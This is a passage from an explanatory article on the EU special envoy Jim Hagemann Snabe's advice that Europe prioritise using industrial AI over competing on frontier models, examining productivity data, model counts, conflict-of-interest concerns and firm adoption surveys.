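# Using AI rather than leading its development: Jim Hagemann Snabe's advice to the European Commission

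## What Snabe told the commissioners

Jim Hagemann Snabe is a Danish businessman who advises the European Commission on industrial AI, the use of artificial intelligence in physical and production processes such as designing parts, running machines, treating patients or growing crops. On 4 September 2026 he spoke at a private seminar for the Commission's 27 members. He told them the European Union should worry less about winning the race to develop AI and more about using it, because use could reverse the slowdown in Europe's productivity growth. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked, and over the long run wages and public budgets cannot grow much faster than it does. Snabe called AI Europe's best chance of speeding up growth in sectors including health care, farming, transport, defence and manufacturing.

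The Commission is the EU's executive. Each of the 27 member states has one commissioner, who is responsible for a policy area such as transport or health, and Ursula von der Leyen is their president. The Commission proposes nearly all EU laws and enforces them, but a proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the national governments agree. The commissioners Snabe addressed therefore decide which laws to propose and where some public money goes. They can influence whether a machine-tool maker in Bavaria adopts AI only indirectly, through the rules it works under and the data and funding it can get.

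The seminar became public about three weeks later, when Zoya Sheftalovich reported on it for Politico, citing two Commission officials whom Politico left unnamed so that they could discuss a private briefing. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa relayed the report at length, and *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised it in English. These accounts paraphrase Snabe only briefly, so it is unclear how strongly he made the point. According to 24 Chasa, he attached a condition to it. He said that useful applications take time to develop, so companies need more room to experiment and to expand what works, and that Europe has to keep a share of the value and avoid depending on a handful of outside suppliers of models, chips or computing power.

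### Development and deployment

Development means designing and training AI models. The most expensive to develop are frontier models, general-purpose models that are among the most capable in existence at a given time. They require huge amounts of compute (the chips and data centres on which models are trained and run). Deployment means putting AI systems to work in firms, hospitals, farms and public services, whoever built them. A hospital in Lyon that buys software to help its radiologists read mammograms is deploying AI, even if a company in California trained the model. The patients benefit wherever the model was trained, but the licence fee goes to the California company, which can raise it or cut off the service. This is why Snabe's condition about outside suppliers matters.

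Using and developing AI overlap in industry. A manufacturer can train an existing model further on readings from its own machines, which is a modest form of development done to put the model to use. Snabe's advice, as the officials described it, concerns the race to build the leading models. It does not call for European firms to stop building smaller models for their own industries.

Snabe's advice is right only if European firms are using less AI than would be profitable, for reasons that policy can change. Using more AI must also raise output by enough, and in enough firms, to make a noticeable difference to the whole economy, and much of the gain must stay in Europe.

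### The seminar for the heads of cabinet

On 28 August, a week before Snabe spoke, an AI expert on the Commission's staff gave a seminar to the commissioners' heads of cabinet, the officials who run each commissioner's private office and settle much of the Commission's business before it reaches the commissioners. The Commission declined to name the expert, saying the post is technical, not political. Politico saw the expert's slides, so the expert's remarks are better documented than Snabe's. The best-known phrases from the two seminars came from the expert.

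The expert granted that the United States and China may lead in building models and computing capacity, and held that Europe could still gain by applying AI in health care, manufacturing and public services. To get there, the slides urged Europe to "reverse the logic" of the debate. The familiar argument starts from the technology, with the question of whether Europe can build a world-leading model. The expert wanted to start from the other end:

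1. Identify the most important uses of AI.
2. Find out what stands in the way of each.
3. Take targeted steps to remove those obstacles.

One example was self-driving vehicles, which makers need to test before mass production, so the remedy is rules that make testing easier. Another was medical treatment tailored to the individual patient. This depends on health records that hospitals cannot freely share, so Snabe suggested protected data spaces. The last was a digital "copilot for farmers" that would give advice based on live farm data and remote sensing. It illustrates the method least well, because the accounts of the slides describe the product but mention no obstacle to it.

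According to 24 Chasa, Snabe also asked the heads of cabinet to consider what AI could make possible in their policy areas that used to be too expensive or impossible, which assumptions might stop holding if cognitive work became drastically cheaper, and how policy could encourage the good outcomes while guarding against the harmful ones. The question about assumptions has the broadest implications. For instance, a permit procedure that allows many months because officials have to read every document themselves is based on the assumption that reading is expensive.

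In the slides, the expert also made a larger economic claim. The expert listed slowing labour productivity, an ageing population, weaker trade and the need to renew infrastructure as brakes on growth, and argued that AI could hasten the changes Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had called for in his influential 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness. AI could do this by speeding up how an economy tries out new ideas, selects among them, expands the good ones and spreads them. This goes further than saying that firms should adopt a useful tool, because a tool that makes a factory 5% more productive raises its output once, whereas an economy that finds and spreads new ideas faster could keep growing faster for years. The accounts attribute this claim to the expert, not to Snabe.

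### What the Commission has said in public

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed to Politico that Snabe spoke at the seminar on 4 September and that it dealt with how Europe can speed up the deployment of industrial AI. Only the two officials reported him saying that leading in AI development matters less.

Von der Leyen, however, said much the same publicly twelve days later, on 16 September, in her State of the Union address, the yearly speech in which the Commission's president sets out priorities to the European Parliament. She said that Europeans need not develop the frontier technology "to be the ones who draw the greatest value from it". Soares and Jahangir (2026), who quote the line in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions*, call it a major shift from her 2025 speech, which described European AI as essential to the continent's future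 independence.

According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), von der Leyen recalled that a German invented the printing press and that people across Western Europe then mastered it, and she said that AI still had to move "from the screen to the real economy and society". She said Europe's advantage lies in industrial companies with good data, which developers can use to train models for particular industries. In its summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission promised initiatives in November for health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, which are almost the same sectors Snabe had named.

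The president was already leaning towards Snabe's view before either seminar. The National (2026) reported on 27 August that she had made the economic case for AI to the annual meeting of Medef, France's largest employers' federation. Snabe could have persuaded her, given the timing, but it is more likely that the president, envoy and staff were working out a common position over the summer.

The Commission still supported AI development in Europe. In July it had opened a call for tenders, backed by €10 billion of public funding, for up to seven AI gigafactories, very large computing sites where European companies could train advanced models. In her September speech, von der Leyen said that Europe needs more computing power and its own AI capabilities, above all for national security. She also wanted to bring the leading AI laboratories together to discuss slowing the most advanced work.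 Politico reported the Commission's economic hopes alongside warnings about AI's risks from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and Cardinal Michael Czerny. The Commission's order of priorities did change, but it is hard to tell from speeches how much.

At the time of the seminars, the plan was for Snabe's team to study individual sectors, pilot projects and the layers of technology beneath AI applications until December, and to draft policies towards the end of the year. From January to March 2027 the team would examine how those policies might affect society, and the final report would follow early in 2027. StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri* reports that the Commission, citing the pace of progress in AI, later turned the report it had expected in March into a strategic document, the blueprint, and that Snabe presented its preliminary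 recommendations on 30 November. The recommendations therefore came out before the months set aside for studying their effects on society.

### What a special adviser can do

Von der Leyen suggested an AI envoy in May 2026, speaking to chief executives at the European Round Table for Industry. An EU envoy is usually a senior diplomat who handles a negotiation, an issue or a region. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *EU Commission chief eyes new AI envoy* that this one was also meant to give new momentum to industrial policy, and that even people inside the Commission were unsure what the job would involve. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, doubted that an envoy could do much about high energy costs and a shortage of capital.

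The Commission appointed Snabe on 3 June 2026; 24 Chasa and some other outlets wrongly give July. He is an unpaid special adviser until 31 March 2027. Special advisers are outside experts whom the commissioners appoint, under public rules, for knowledge that the Commission lacks in-house. Snabe advises von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology, and a team of Commission staff helps him write his report. He cannot propose a law or commit money, and his recommendations are not binding. He does have access to the commissioners, and he had access to von der Leyen before his appointment. Padova News' *Hagemann Snabe’s Influence on EU Policy* describes records of nine teleconferences between 2020 and 2022 in which she discussed the Green Deal, her climate programme, with Snabe and two other industrialists.

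Snabe's remit covers data centres and chips, "foundational AI technologies" such as large language models, and the application of AI across industrial sectors, according to the European Commission's announcement, *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. He therefore advises on development as well as deployment, although the Commission presented him as the man to support "deployment and uptake". Regnier said in June that the role concerned industrial application and innovation, not legislation. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which also gives Snabe the task of helping to keep technological innovation and EU law coherent, or with the blueprint, which recommends simpler rules.

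### The dispute over his interests

Snabe's other positions matter if he advises on rules as well as on machines. Since 2018 he has chaired the supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers of Siemens, a German company that sells industrial AI. Siemens also lobbied to loosen the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* reports that lawmakers agreed on 7 May, less than a month before the appointment, to move most AI in factory machinery from that law to separate machinery rules, except where a failure could directly endanger health or safety. Snabe suspended his seats on the advisory board of Google Cloud and the board of C3.ai, an American business-software company, but kept the Siemens chair. By his own account he also owns shares in an American AI company. Siemens stands to earn more if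 European factories buy more AI, so his advice aligns with his interests. This doesn't show that the advice is wrong, but it is a good reason to want support for it from people who wouldn't profit from those sales.

The Commission says it checked for conflicts of interest before the appointment and found none. It has not published the assessment, and it refused to release several documents about the appointment to members of the European Parliament and to Politico. Four campaign groups, including Transparency International and LobbyControl, sent the Commission their objections on 10 June and say they got no answer, according to Világgazdaság's *Von der Leyen nevezte ki, most fél Brüsszel ellene fordult* (2026). The groups, which want the Commission to revoke the appointment, then complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions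 but cannot overturn their decisions. Anjinho opened an inquiry and gave the Commission until 29 September to respond. According to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*, she is examining whether the Commission properly identified, assessed and managed any actual or potential conflict. The inquiry was still open on 1 December, the news agency dpa reported in Rhein-Zeitung. Snabe rejected the charge and told dpa that he knows how to keep his different responsibilities apart.

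## The case for competing on use instead of frontier models

Snabe has not laid out his argument step by step, but the blueprint and an interview he gave just before presenting it contain all the parts. It goes roughly like this:

1. Europe needs faster productivity growth.
2. Europe is so far behind in frontier models that catching up would cost more than it is worth.
3. Most of the value of AI comes from using it.
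4. Europe has engineering skill and industrial data that others lack.
5. European firms can buy the models they need, or adapt existing models to their industries.

If all five are true, Europe should put deployment first. Hardly anyone disputes that Europe needs growth or that it is behind. People disagree mainly about how much its industrial data is worth and whether a region that doesn't build the best models can manage with models built elsewhere.

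The argument isn't new. In October 2025 the European Commission opened its Apply AI Strategy by calling the development and adoption of AI a "unique window of opportunity" for productivity. The strategy mentioned the two together, while Snabe puts adoption ahead of development.

### Europe's growth problem

Snabe told the Financial Times that AI could hardly have arrived at a better moment for Europe, which has slow growth, lost competitiveness and an ageing population, in an interview relayed by Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*. The Albanian-language news site Mesazhi lists the blueprint's figures for each problem. Annual growth fell from 5% in the decades after the Second World War to 0.5% in recent years. The gap between American and EU output widened from 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. The EU stands to lose 30 million workers by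 2050.

Growth has fallen, but these end points exaggerate the decline. Countries that were rebuilding after a war, with growing workforces and millions of people leaving farms for factories, could grow at 5%, which no rich economy can do now. The 0.5% figure is about the EU's growth rate in 2023, a bad year that followed a jump in energy prices. In 2024 the EU grew by about 1%.

The output gap figure comes from Draghi's 2024 report, *The future of European competitiveness*, which measures the gap in constant prices. The report also gives the gap per person, adjusted for purchasing power, which widened only from 31% to 34%. A good part of the apparent doubling therefore comes from America's faster population growth. The gap per person is still large, and Draghi attributes about 70% of it to Europe's lower productivity.

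The loss of workers makes the strongest case for urgency. The EU's labour force is a little over 200 million people, so losing 30 million would shrink it by about a seventh. To keep total output the same, each remaining worker would have to produce about a sixth more, which requires productivity growth of roughly 0.6% a year until 2050. Draghi similarly calculates that if productivity keeps growing at its average rate since 2015, the EU's economy will be no bigger in 2050 than it is today.

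Europe needs productivity growth, but Draghi's explanation of how it fell behind complicates Snabe's argument. Draghi found that, excluding the technology sector, European productivity had grown about as fast as American productivity over the previous twenty years. This suggests that Europe lost ground because it had so few large technology companies, which is more a failure to develop technology than to use it.

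Other economists explain the gap differently. In a 2008 article, *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States*, Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer broke the gap down by industry and traced much of America's lead after 1995 to services such as retail and wholesale trade, which buy computers rather than make them. Both explanations are probably correct. Draghi wanted Europe to produce more technology and also to bring AI into its strategic industries, and Snabe has mainly taken up the second recommendation.

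### How far behind Europe is in development

In 2025 the United States produced 59 notable AI models, China 35, and Europe, including the United Kingdom, two, according to the blueprint's figures as reported in Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China*. Some outlets describe these as the most advanced models, including Fakti.bg in *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*, but "notable" is a much looser standard.

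The term belongs to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of these tests:

- It was the best in the world at some task of genuine interest, usually as shown by a recognised benchmark.
- Other researchers have cited it more than 5,000 times.
- It cost over $1 million to train, or at least 1% of what the most expensive model so far cost, whichever is greater.
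- More than a million people use it each month.
- It matters to the history of the field, or Epoch's staff judge it as notable as the others.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, uses the same database but counts fewer models. It lists 50 American models for 2025, 30 Chinese and two European, one from France and one from the United Kingdom, so the EU has one. A model belongs to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there, so a joint project can count for more than one country. Stanford copied the database on 12 February 2026, and Epoch can take months to add a less prominent model. The blueprint's figures probably come from a later copy, after Epoch had added nine American models, five Chinese ones and no European ones.

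The same lag makes it risky to compare years. *Number of notable AI models by organisation, 2024* (Mumanyi, 2025) shows that the previous edition of the survey credited the United States with 40 models in 2024, China with 15 and Europe with three. Stanford HAI found that releases fell in every major region in 2025, yet comparing the two editions suggests that they rose in America and China. Both can be true only if Epoch had since added many models to its list for 2024. Epoch has also changed its rules. An older description, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, required only 1,000 citations. The counts are useful for little beyond comparing regions at a single moment.

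They also give a world-leading model the same weight as one that won a single narrow benchmark. Epoch AI's count of models trained with large amounts of computation includes 45 from the EU and 42 from the United Kingdom. European developers do build large models, but very few of them stand out. In an analysis with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model to lead the world in capability since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months.

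Money explains part of this. Europe attracted only 5–6% of the world's private investment in AI in the year before the blueprint. The gap used to be smaller. McKinsey's *Accelerating Europe's AI adoption*, which takes its totals from Stanford's 2025 survey, puts AI investment between 2020 and 2024 at $300 billion in the United States, $62 billion in Europe and $58 billion in China. Europe had about 15% of that three-way total, though the newer figure is a share of the whole world's investment, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Surprisingly, China built far more notable models than Europe on slightly less money. These totals probably miss much of what Chinese technology companies spend out of their own revenue, but investment alone still doesn't explain Europe's position.

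None of this proves that Europe cannot catch up. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the answers of more than 100 experts whom the AI Office asked about this. The experts agreed that Europe lacks the computing infrastructure and late-stage capital that frontier models require. They wanted the EU to remove the barriers to both, and some also wanted it to back a few risky projects in which Europe could take the lead, including alternatives to today's methods.

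Snabe hasn't given up on frontier models either. ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026) reports that the blueprint calls for stronger European ones so that the continent can be at the forefront of research and cybersecurity. Von der Leyen went further when she received it, saying that Europe has to be able to create tomorrow's frontier technologies as well as use them, according to Teleborsa's *Von der Leyen riceve il blueprint sull'AI industriale* (2026). This differs considerably from her position in September. What remains of the original advice is a question of priorities, specifically how much Europe should spend to narrow a gap that it is unlikely to close soon.

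### Why use might matter more than invention

The best historical support for Snabe comes from *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding argues that some countries pulled ahead during past industrial revolutions through diffusion, meaning that they spread a general-purpose technology more widely through their economies than others did. A general-purpose technology is one that nearly every industry can use, that keeps improving for decades, and that leads its users to further inventions. A common alternative explanation is that the leading countries invented the great new industries of their time and took the profits before anyone could catch up.

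In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the world's best chemical industry, yet the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal to exact shapes. American makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars used them to produce interchangeable parts in large numbers. Technical schools and land-grant colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, and standard screw threads let one factory's parts fit another's machines. Germany's lead in chemistry did not necessarily make its factories in other industries, such as sewing machines, more productive.

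If AI works the same way, the country with the most engineers who can use a model in a foundry or a hospital is likely to gain the most, regardless of who trained the model. This seems close to Snabe's view. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) quotes him saying that AI's "real value comes from responsible, human-centric transformation of our societies and businesses."

The parallel has limits, though. Ding's argument rests on only three industrial revolutions, and the Americans didn't only use machine tools. They also invented some of the best ones, just as they later both invented and spread the computer. So the history is good evidence that inventing a technology isn't enough, but weaker evidence that a country can leave the inventing to others, because America never had to worry that a foreign supplier would stop selling it lathes. AI may also favour the leaders more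 than earlier technologies did, because AI models now do part of the work of designing their successors, which lathes never did. A lead in AI could therefore last longer than the German dye makers' lead did.

Economists have a separate reason to think that users do well. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, while nearly all the rest went to customers, mostly through lower prices. That figure is an average over half a century and many competitive industries, so a handful of AI companies with few rivals might well keep more. Even if they kept ten times as much, about four-fifths of the value would still go to users.

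### The advantages of moving second

Luis Garicano, a Spanish economist and former member of the European Parliament, has argued that Europe should be a smart second mover in AI. The pioneer in any market pays for the failed experiments, while later entrants can copy what worked, often at a much lower cost. In their 1993 article *Pioneer Advantage*, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis tested the general idea on about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers had failed. The companies that became early market leaders and had long-term success had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

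With AI the wait is much shorter. The Chinese models trail the frontier by seven months on average, and 14 at most. Many of them are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines. Their current licences set almost no limits on use, modification or redistribution, according to The Decoder, a German technology news site. A European firm that can accept being some months behind the frontier therefore gets a very good model for little more than the cost of running it. A seven-month delay matters little to a factory that takes two years to change a production line, but it could be disastrous for a bank defending itself against hackers who have the newest model.

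Snabe wants Europe to be first in industrial applications of AI and a second mover only in models. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe’s AI lag*, he writes that Europe has "roughly 12-18 months" to speed up and find its direction. That deadline fits badly with the history of machine tools, which took decades to spread and most benefited countries that built up skills over a generation. It makes more sense as a warning about competitors, who also know this history.

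### China is deploying too

The Chinese government adopted its own strategy for putting AI to use, "AI Plus", in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It isn't clear what would count as penetration, so the targets are better read as a strong signal to officials and state-owned companies than as a forecast.

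China also has a head start in the physical world, where Snabe hopes Europe will win. Stanford HAI notes that China installs more industrial robots than any other country. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 installations there in 2024, more than half of the world's total, compared with about 85,000 in all of Europe. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that AI gives European companies a competitive advantage only if they adopt it faster and more deeply than their rivals abroad.

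In a 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit", Ding found that the country did much worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them, which gives Europeans a reason not to despair. AI Plus could be an attempt to fix that deficit.

Much of the benefit of using AI doesn't depend on beating other countries. If AI helps a hospital in Lyon catch tumours earlier, its patients gain just as much when a hospital in Shenzhen does the same. Paul Krugman argued in *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (1994) that living standards depend overwhelmingly on a country's own productivity, not on its productivity compared with others. The exceptions are industries that sell in world markets, such as cars and machine tools, where a Chinese competitor that cuts its costs first can take a European firm's customers. Snabe treats productivity and leadership as one goal, but only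 leadership requires Europe to be faster than China, so the case for deploying AI holds even if Europe is slower.

### Engineering skill and industrial data

Snabe is confident because European companies often have the data that industrial AI needs. Large language models learned mostly from text that anyone could collect, but industrial AI needs records that aren't on the web, such as twenty years of vibration readings from a compressor, with notes on which bearings failed and when. The company that built or ran the compressor has those records. "In the physical world, models and chips are not enough," Snabe writes; developers also need engineering knowledge, data and a place to use the AI. Manufacturers still produce nearly 15% of the EU's GDP, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why targeting specific industry needs can make Europe an AI powerhouse* (2025), so Europe has plenty of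 such places.

Most of this is plausible, but "that others lack" is too strong. The AI laboratories in California lack the compressor readings, but American makers of turbines and tractors have their own data, and China, with the largest manufacturing sector in the world, must have more than anyone. So European data is mainly an advantage over the companies that build general models, which would like to have it. The AI Office's experts saw the industrial base similarly, as something that gives the EU leverage with foreign suppliers.

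The larger difficulty is that the data sits inside thousands of separate firms. When the Commission proposed its Data Act in 2022, it said that 80% of industrial data was never used. A particular fault may occur only twice in ten years at a single plant, too seldom for a model to learn to predict it. Combining data from a hundred plants would provide enough examples, but the plants may belong to competitors who fear giving away their costs and methods. The manufacturer of a machine and the factory that runs it may also both claim its readings. Mesazhi reports that Snabe wants companies to build shared pools of data under standard agreements, which would settle who has access, who owns the resulting models and how the partners divide the benefits.

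A large company such as Siemens has enough machines in the field to train useful models on its own readings, but a toolmaker with 60 employees does not. Until firms pool their data, only Europe's biggest manufacturers will have an advantage, even though the continent as a whole has the data for a broader one.

### General models against specialised ones

Snabe told the Financial Times that the EU should invest in specialised models for industry rather than compete at any cost with the more expensive frontier models of the United States and China. The danger is that the next general model will outperform the specialised ones at their own tasks. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, a 2023 paper by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, showed how this can happen in medicine. With better prompts, GPT-4, a general model with no additional medical training,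 beat Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained specially for medicine, on a standard set of nine medical benchmarks, ending a lead that had lasted a few months.

General models have improved enormously since then. In July 2026, the AI Office's experts noted that frontier models had gone from struggling with basic tasks to approaching the limits of what current tests can measure within about three years. They called models behind the frontier "an imperfect substitute". This is the most serious objection to Snabe's advice, because the Commission chose the experts who raised it and because it applies to cheap open-weight models as much as to specialised ones.

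The 2026 evidence is mixed, however. Stanford's survey reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4, a leading American model of 2025, on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Its developers achieved this largely by choosing and cleaning their training data carefully. OLMo is a general model, but a specialised developer with good records can also select its data carefully. Stanford HAI also found that AI could win a mathematical Olympiad and still not tell the time. Such gaps tend to close quickly, so they are a poor basis for an industrial strategy, but they show that skill with text and proofs doesn't automatically carry over to reading a dial.

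Whether a specialised model beats a general one probably depends on the kind of data. Medical exam questions consist of text, and general models are trained on more medical text than any doctor has read. GraphCast, a specialised weather forecasting model from Google DeepMind, was trained on decades of atmospheric measurements, and Epoch AI uses it as an example of a model that became the best at its task. Vibration readings and furnace temperatures are more like weather records than exam questions. A general model can't predict how a firm's furnace will behave without the firm's readings, however capable it is. But for contracts, manuals, customer emails and most software, a European firm would be foolish to pay for a specialised model that next year's general model will beat.

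Firms' choices also don't have to be permanent. A manufacturer can keep its readings in order, adapt the best model available today, and do the same with a better one when it comes out. Each new general model then makes the data more useful instead of making the investment worthless. For the EU, this suggests spending on data and on people who know how to adapt models, and being much more sceptical about training large industrial models from scratch. It also means Europe will keep needing new models from whoever develops them. Europe can't take that supply for granted. As von der Leyen pointed out when she received the blueprint, the United States restricted access to frontier models in June 2026 and China proposed export controls in October.

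## How many European firms use AI, and what stops the rest

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports that 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025. This adoption rate, which people often cite as evidence that Europe uses too little AI, is already out of date. It also measures the use of office chatbots much better than the use of the industrial AI that Snabe wants to see more of.

### What Eurostat counts

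The figure comes from a yearly survey in which national statistical offices ask firms with at least ten employees about their information technology. The survey leaves out farms, mines and the financial sector, according to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. It also leaves out hospitals and public administration, so it doesn't measure AI use in health care or farming, two of the sectors Snabe named.

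A firm counts as an AI user if it uses at least one of the technologies listed in the questionnaire. According to Insider.gr's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), these include software that analyses text, recognises speech or images, generates text or program code, learns from data, or automates workflows, as well as machines that move autonomously. A firm that buys one chatbot licence therefore counts the same as one that rebuilds a production line around AI.

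When firms in 27 countries are asked whether they use AI, their answers depend on what they think AI is. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* put Denmark's adoption rate at 24% in 2021 and 15% in 2023. It is unlikely that more than a third of Danish users gave up AI just as ChatGPT came out, so firms probably understood the question differently in 2023.

Surveys that define AI use more broadly find much higher rates. Romania had the EU's lowest rate in 2025, at 5.2%, but cursdeguvernare.ro's *Doar 3% dintre firmele cu minim 10 angajați au integrat AI* reports that 61.7% of the 1,003 Romanian firms surveyed by telephone in the summer of 2026 used AI. Some of the difference comes from a year's growth, but the newer survey also counted employees' informal use of chatbots. Cyprus Mail's *Euro area firms embrace AI but deep adoption still limited* (2026) reports that European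 Central Bank (ECB) economists found around 70% of euro area firms used some AI in 2025, but only 7% called their use significant.

### Growth since 2023

Eurostat found that the share of European firms using AI rose only slightly at first, from 7.7% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2023. It then jumped to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). Most of the growth probably came from generative AI, which firms can subscribe to monthly and use in a web browser. EU Reporter notes that in 2024 the share of firms using AI to analyse text rose by 4 percentage points and the share using it to generate language rose by 3.3.

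The newest EU-wide figure is for 2025, but several national offices have published results for 2026, and most show large increases. In Denmark, the share of firms using AI rose from 42% to 59%, according to B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026). Finland's share rose 17 points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Germany's rose from 26% to 37%, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Latvia's rose only 6 points, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). If the increases in other countries were in the same range, the EU average for 2026 will be about 30%.

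Adoption rates still vary widely between countries. In 2025 Denmark's rate was eight times Romania's, and Poland, Bulgaria, Greece and Cyprus were all below 10%. But adoption is also rising in the countries at the bottom. Bulgaria's rate doubled to 17.2% in 2026, according to Vesti.bg's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, BgGPT* (2026). That is slightly higher than Denmark's rate in 2023, so by this measure Bulgaria is about three years behind Denmark.

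### Large and small firms

In 2025, 55% of large EU firms (250 or more employees) used AI, compared with 17% of small ones (10 to 49). AI World calculates that this gap grew from 24 percentage points in 2023 to 38 in 2025. In Germany, the gap widened again in 2026, to 40 points, with 73% of large firms and 33% of small ones using AI. But small German firms are catching up in relative terms, because their rate of AI use grew by more than two-fifths that year, while the rate among large firms grew by less than a third.

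The same ambiguity affects a forecast from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports that the OECD expects the divide to persist without targeted support, with large firms' adoption rate almost 80% above the average by 2030. In 2025 it was 160% above the average (52% against 20%), so the forecast implies that the relative gap will halve.

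Small firms may use less AI mainly because they use less software of any kind. In the Romanian survey, more than half of firms with 10 to 25 employees had none of eight basic digital tools, compared with 3% of large firms. Of the firms with none of these tools, 33% used AI, compared with 91% of firms with three or more. Among equally digitalised firms, size had no significant effect on AI use, according to cursdeguvernare.ro.

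### What firms use AI for

EU firms use AI most for marketing and sales and for organising administration and management, while logistics is among the least common uses, according to Mreža's *Skoro 20 % tvrtki u EU koristi AI*. In 2025, 63% of information and communication firms used AI. Outside that industry and professional services, no sector exceeded 25%, and the share in construction was 11%.

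Far fewer firms use industrial AI than the headline adoption rate suggests. In Czechia, 31% of firms used AI in 2026 to generate text, program code or speech, but only 8% used machine learning to analyse data and 5% used image recognition, according to Podnikatel.cz's *Zdvojnásobil se počet českých firem, které používají AI*. Factories need image recognition to find defects such as cracked castings. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that image recognition and process automation were the two uses most closely linked with higher labour productivity. Europe's adoption rate could therefore double again with little change in how factories operate.

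### Whether American firms use more

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks. The latest result is 25%, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction* (2026). This looks higher than Europe's 20%, but the two surveys differ in nearly everything:

| | Eurostat | US Census Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | 10 or more employees | Any business with employees |
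| Period | Current use, no set period | The last two weeks |
| Question | Any technology on a list | AI in any business function |
| Latest figure | 20% (2025) | 25% (autumn 2026) |

The share of firms that report using AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the US Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which many firms would not take to include drafting emails. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) plots the answers before and after the change. About 12% of large American firms said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. Some of them must have started using AI in those five months, but the new wording probably explains most of the jump. There may soon be another jump, because since 19 October 2026 a presidential order has required the survey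 to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to mean AI.

The different size limits explain almost none of the difference between the European and American figures. Among American firms, 23% of those with one to four employees reported using AI, compared with 22% of those with 10 to 19. Dropping the smallest firms would leave the American figure at roughly 24% or 25%.

The two-week limit probably matters more. A firm that generates pictures for a brochure every spring counts as a user in Europe but usually not in America. Firms reading Eurostat's list may also remember software they wouldn't have thought of as AI. Both differences raise the European figure relative to the American one, though nobody has measured by how much. They may be why 55% of large European firms reported using AI in 2025, compared with 41% of large American firms in October 2026.

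The difference in dates, however, makes Europe look worse. Europe's 20% is from 2025, and the American rate was only about 18% at the end of that year (Federal Reserve, 2026). In 2026, the European rate would be near 30%, compared with America's 25%.

The fairest comparison comes from a 2025 European Investment Bank survey that asked firms in the EU and the United States the same question. Almost the same share used generative AI in both places, a little over a third. So there is little evidence that a smaller proportion of European firms than American firms use AI. European firms may still use it less intensively, which a count of firms would miss. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the Census survey, found that 18% of American firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of the workers.

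European firms use AI about as much as American firms do, which weakens the idea that Europe is falling behind in using AI as well as in developing it. Snabe's argument can still hold, because it depends only on European firms using less AI than would be profitable.

### Where firms stop

Suppose a toolmaker with 60 employees inspects its milled parts by eye and loses money on the scratched ones it misses. A camera with image recognition could detect them.

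The toolmaker first has to discover that this is possible. In 2025, 20% of EU firms used AI, 11% had considered it without adopting it, and 69% had never considered it. In Germany, about half of firms still had never considered it in 2026. Some of these firms may be right to ignore AI. A roofing company with 12 employees, for example, may have little use for it. In the ECB study, smaller firms were more likely to see AI as irrelevant to their work.

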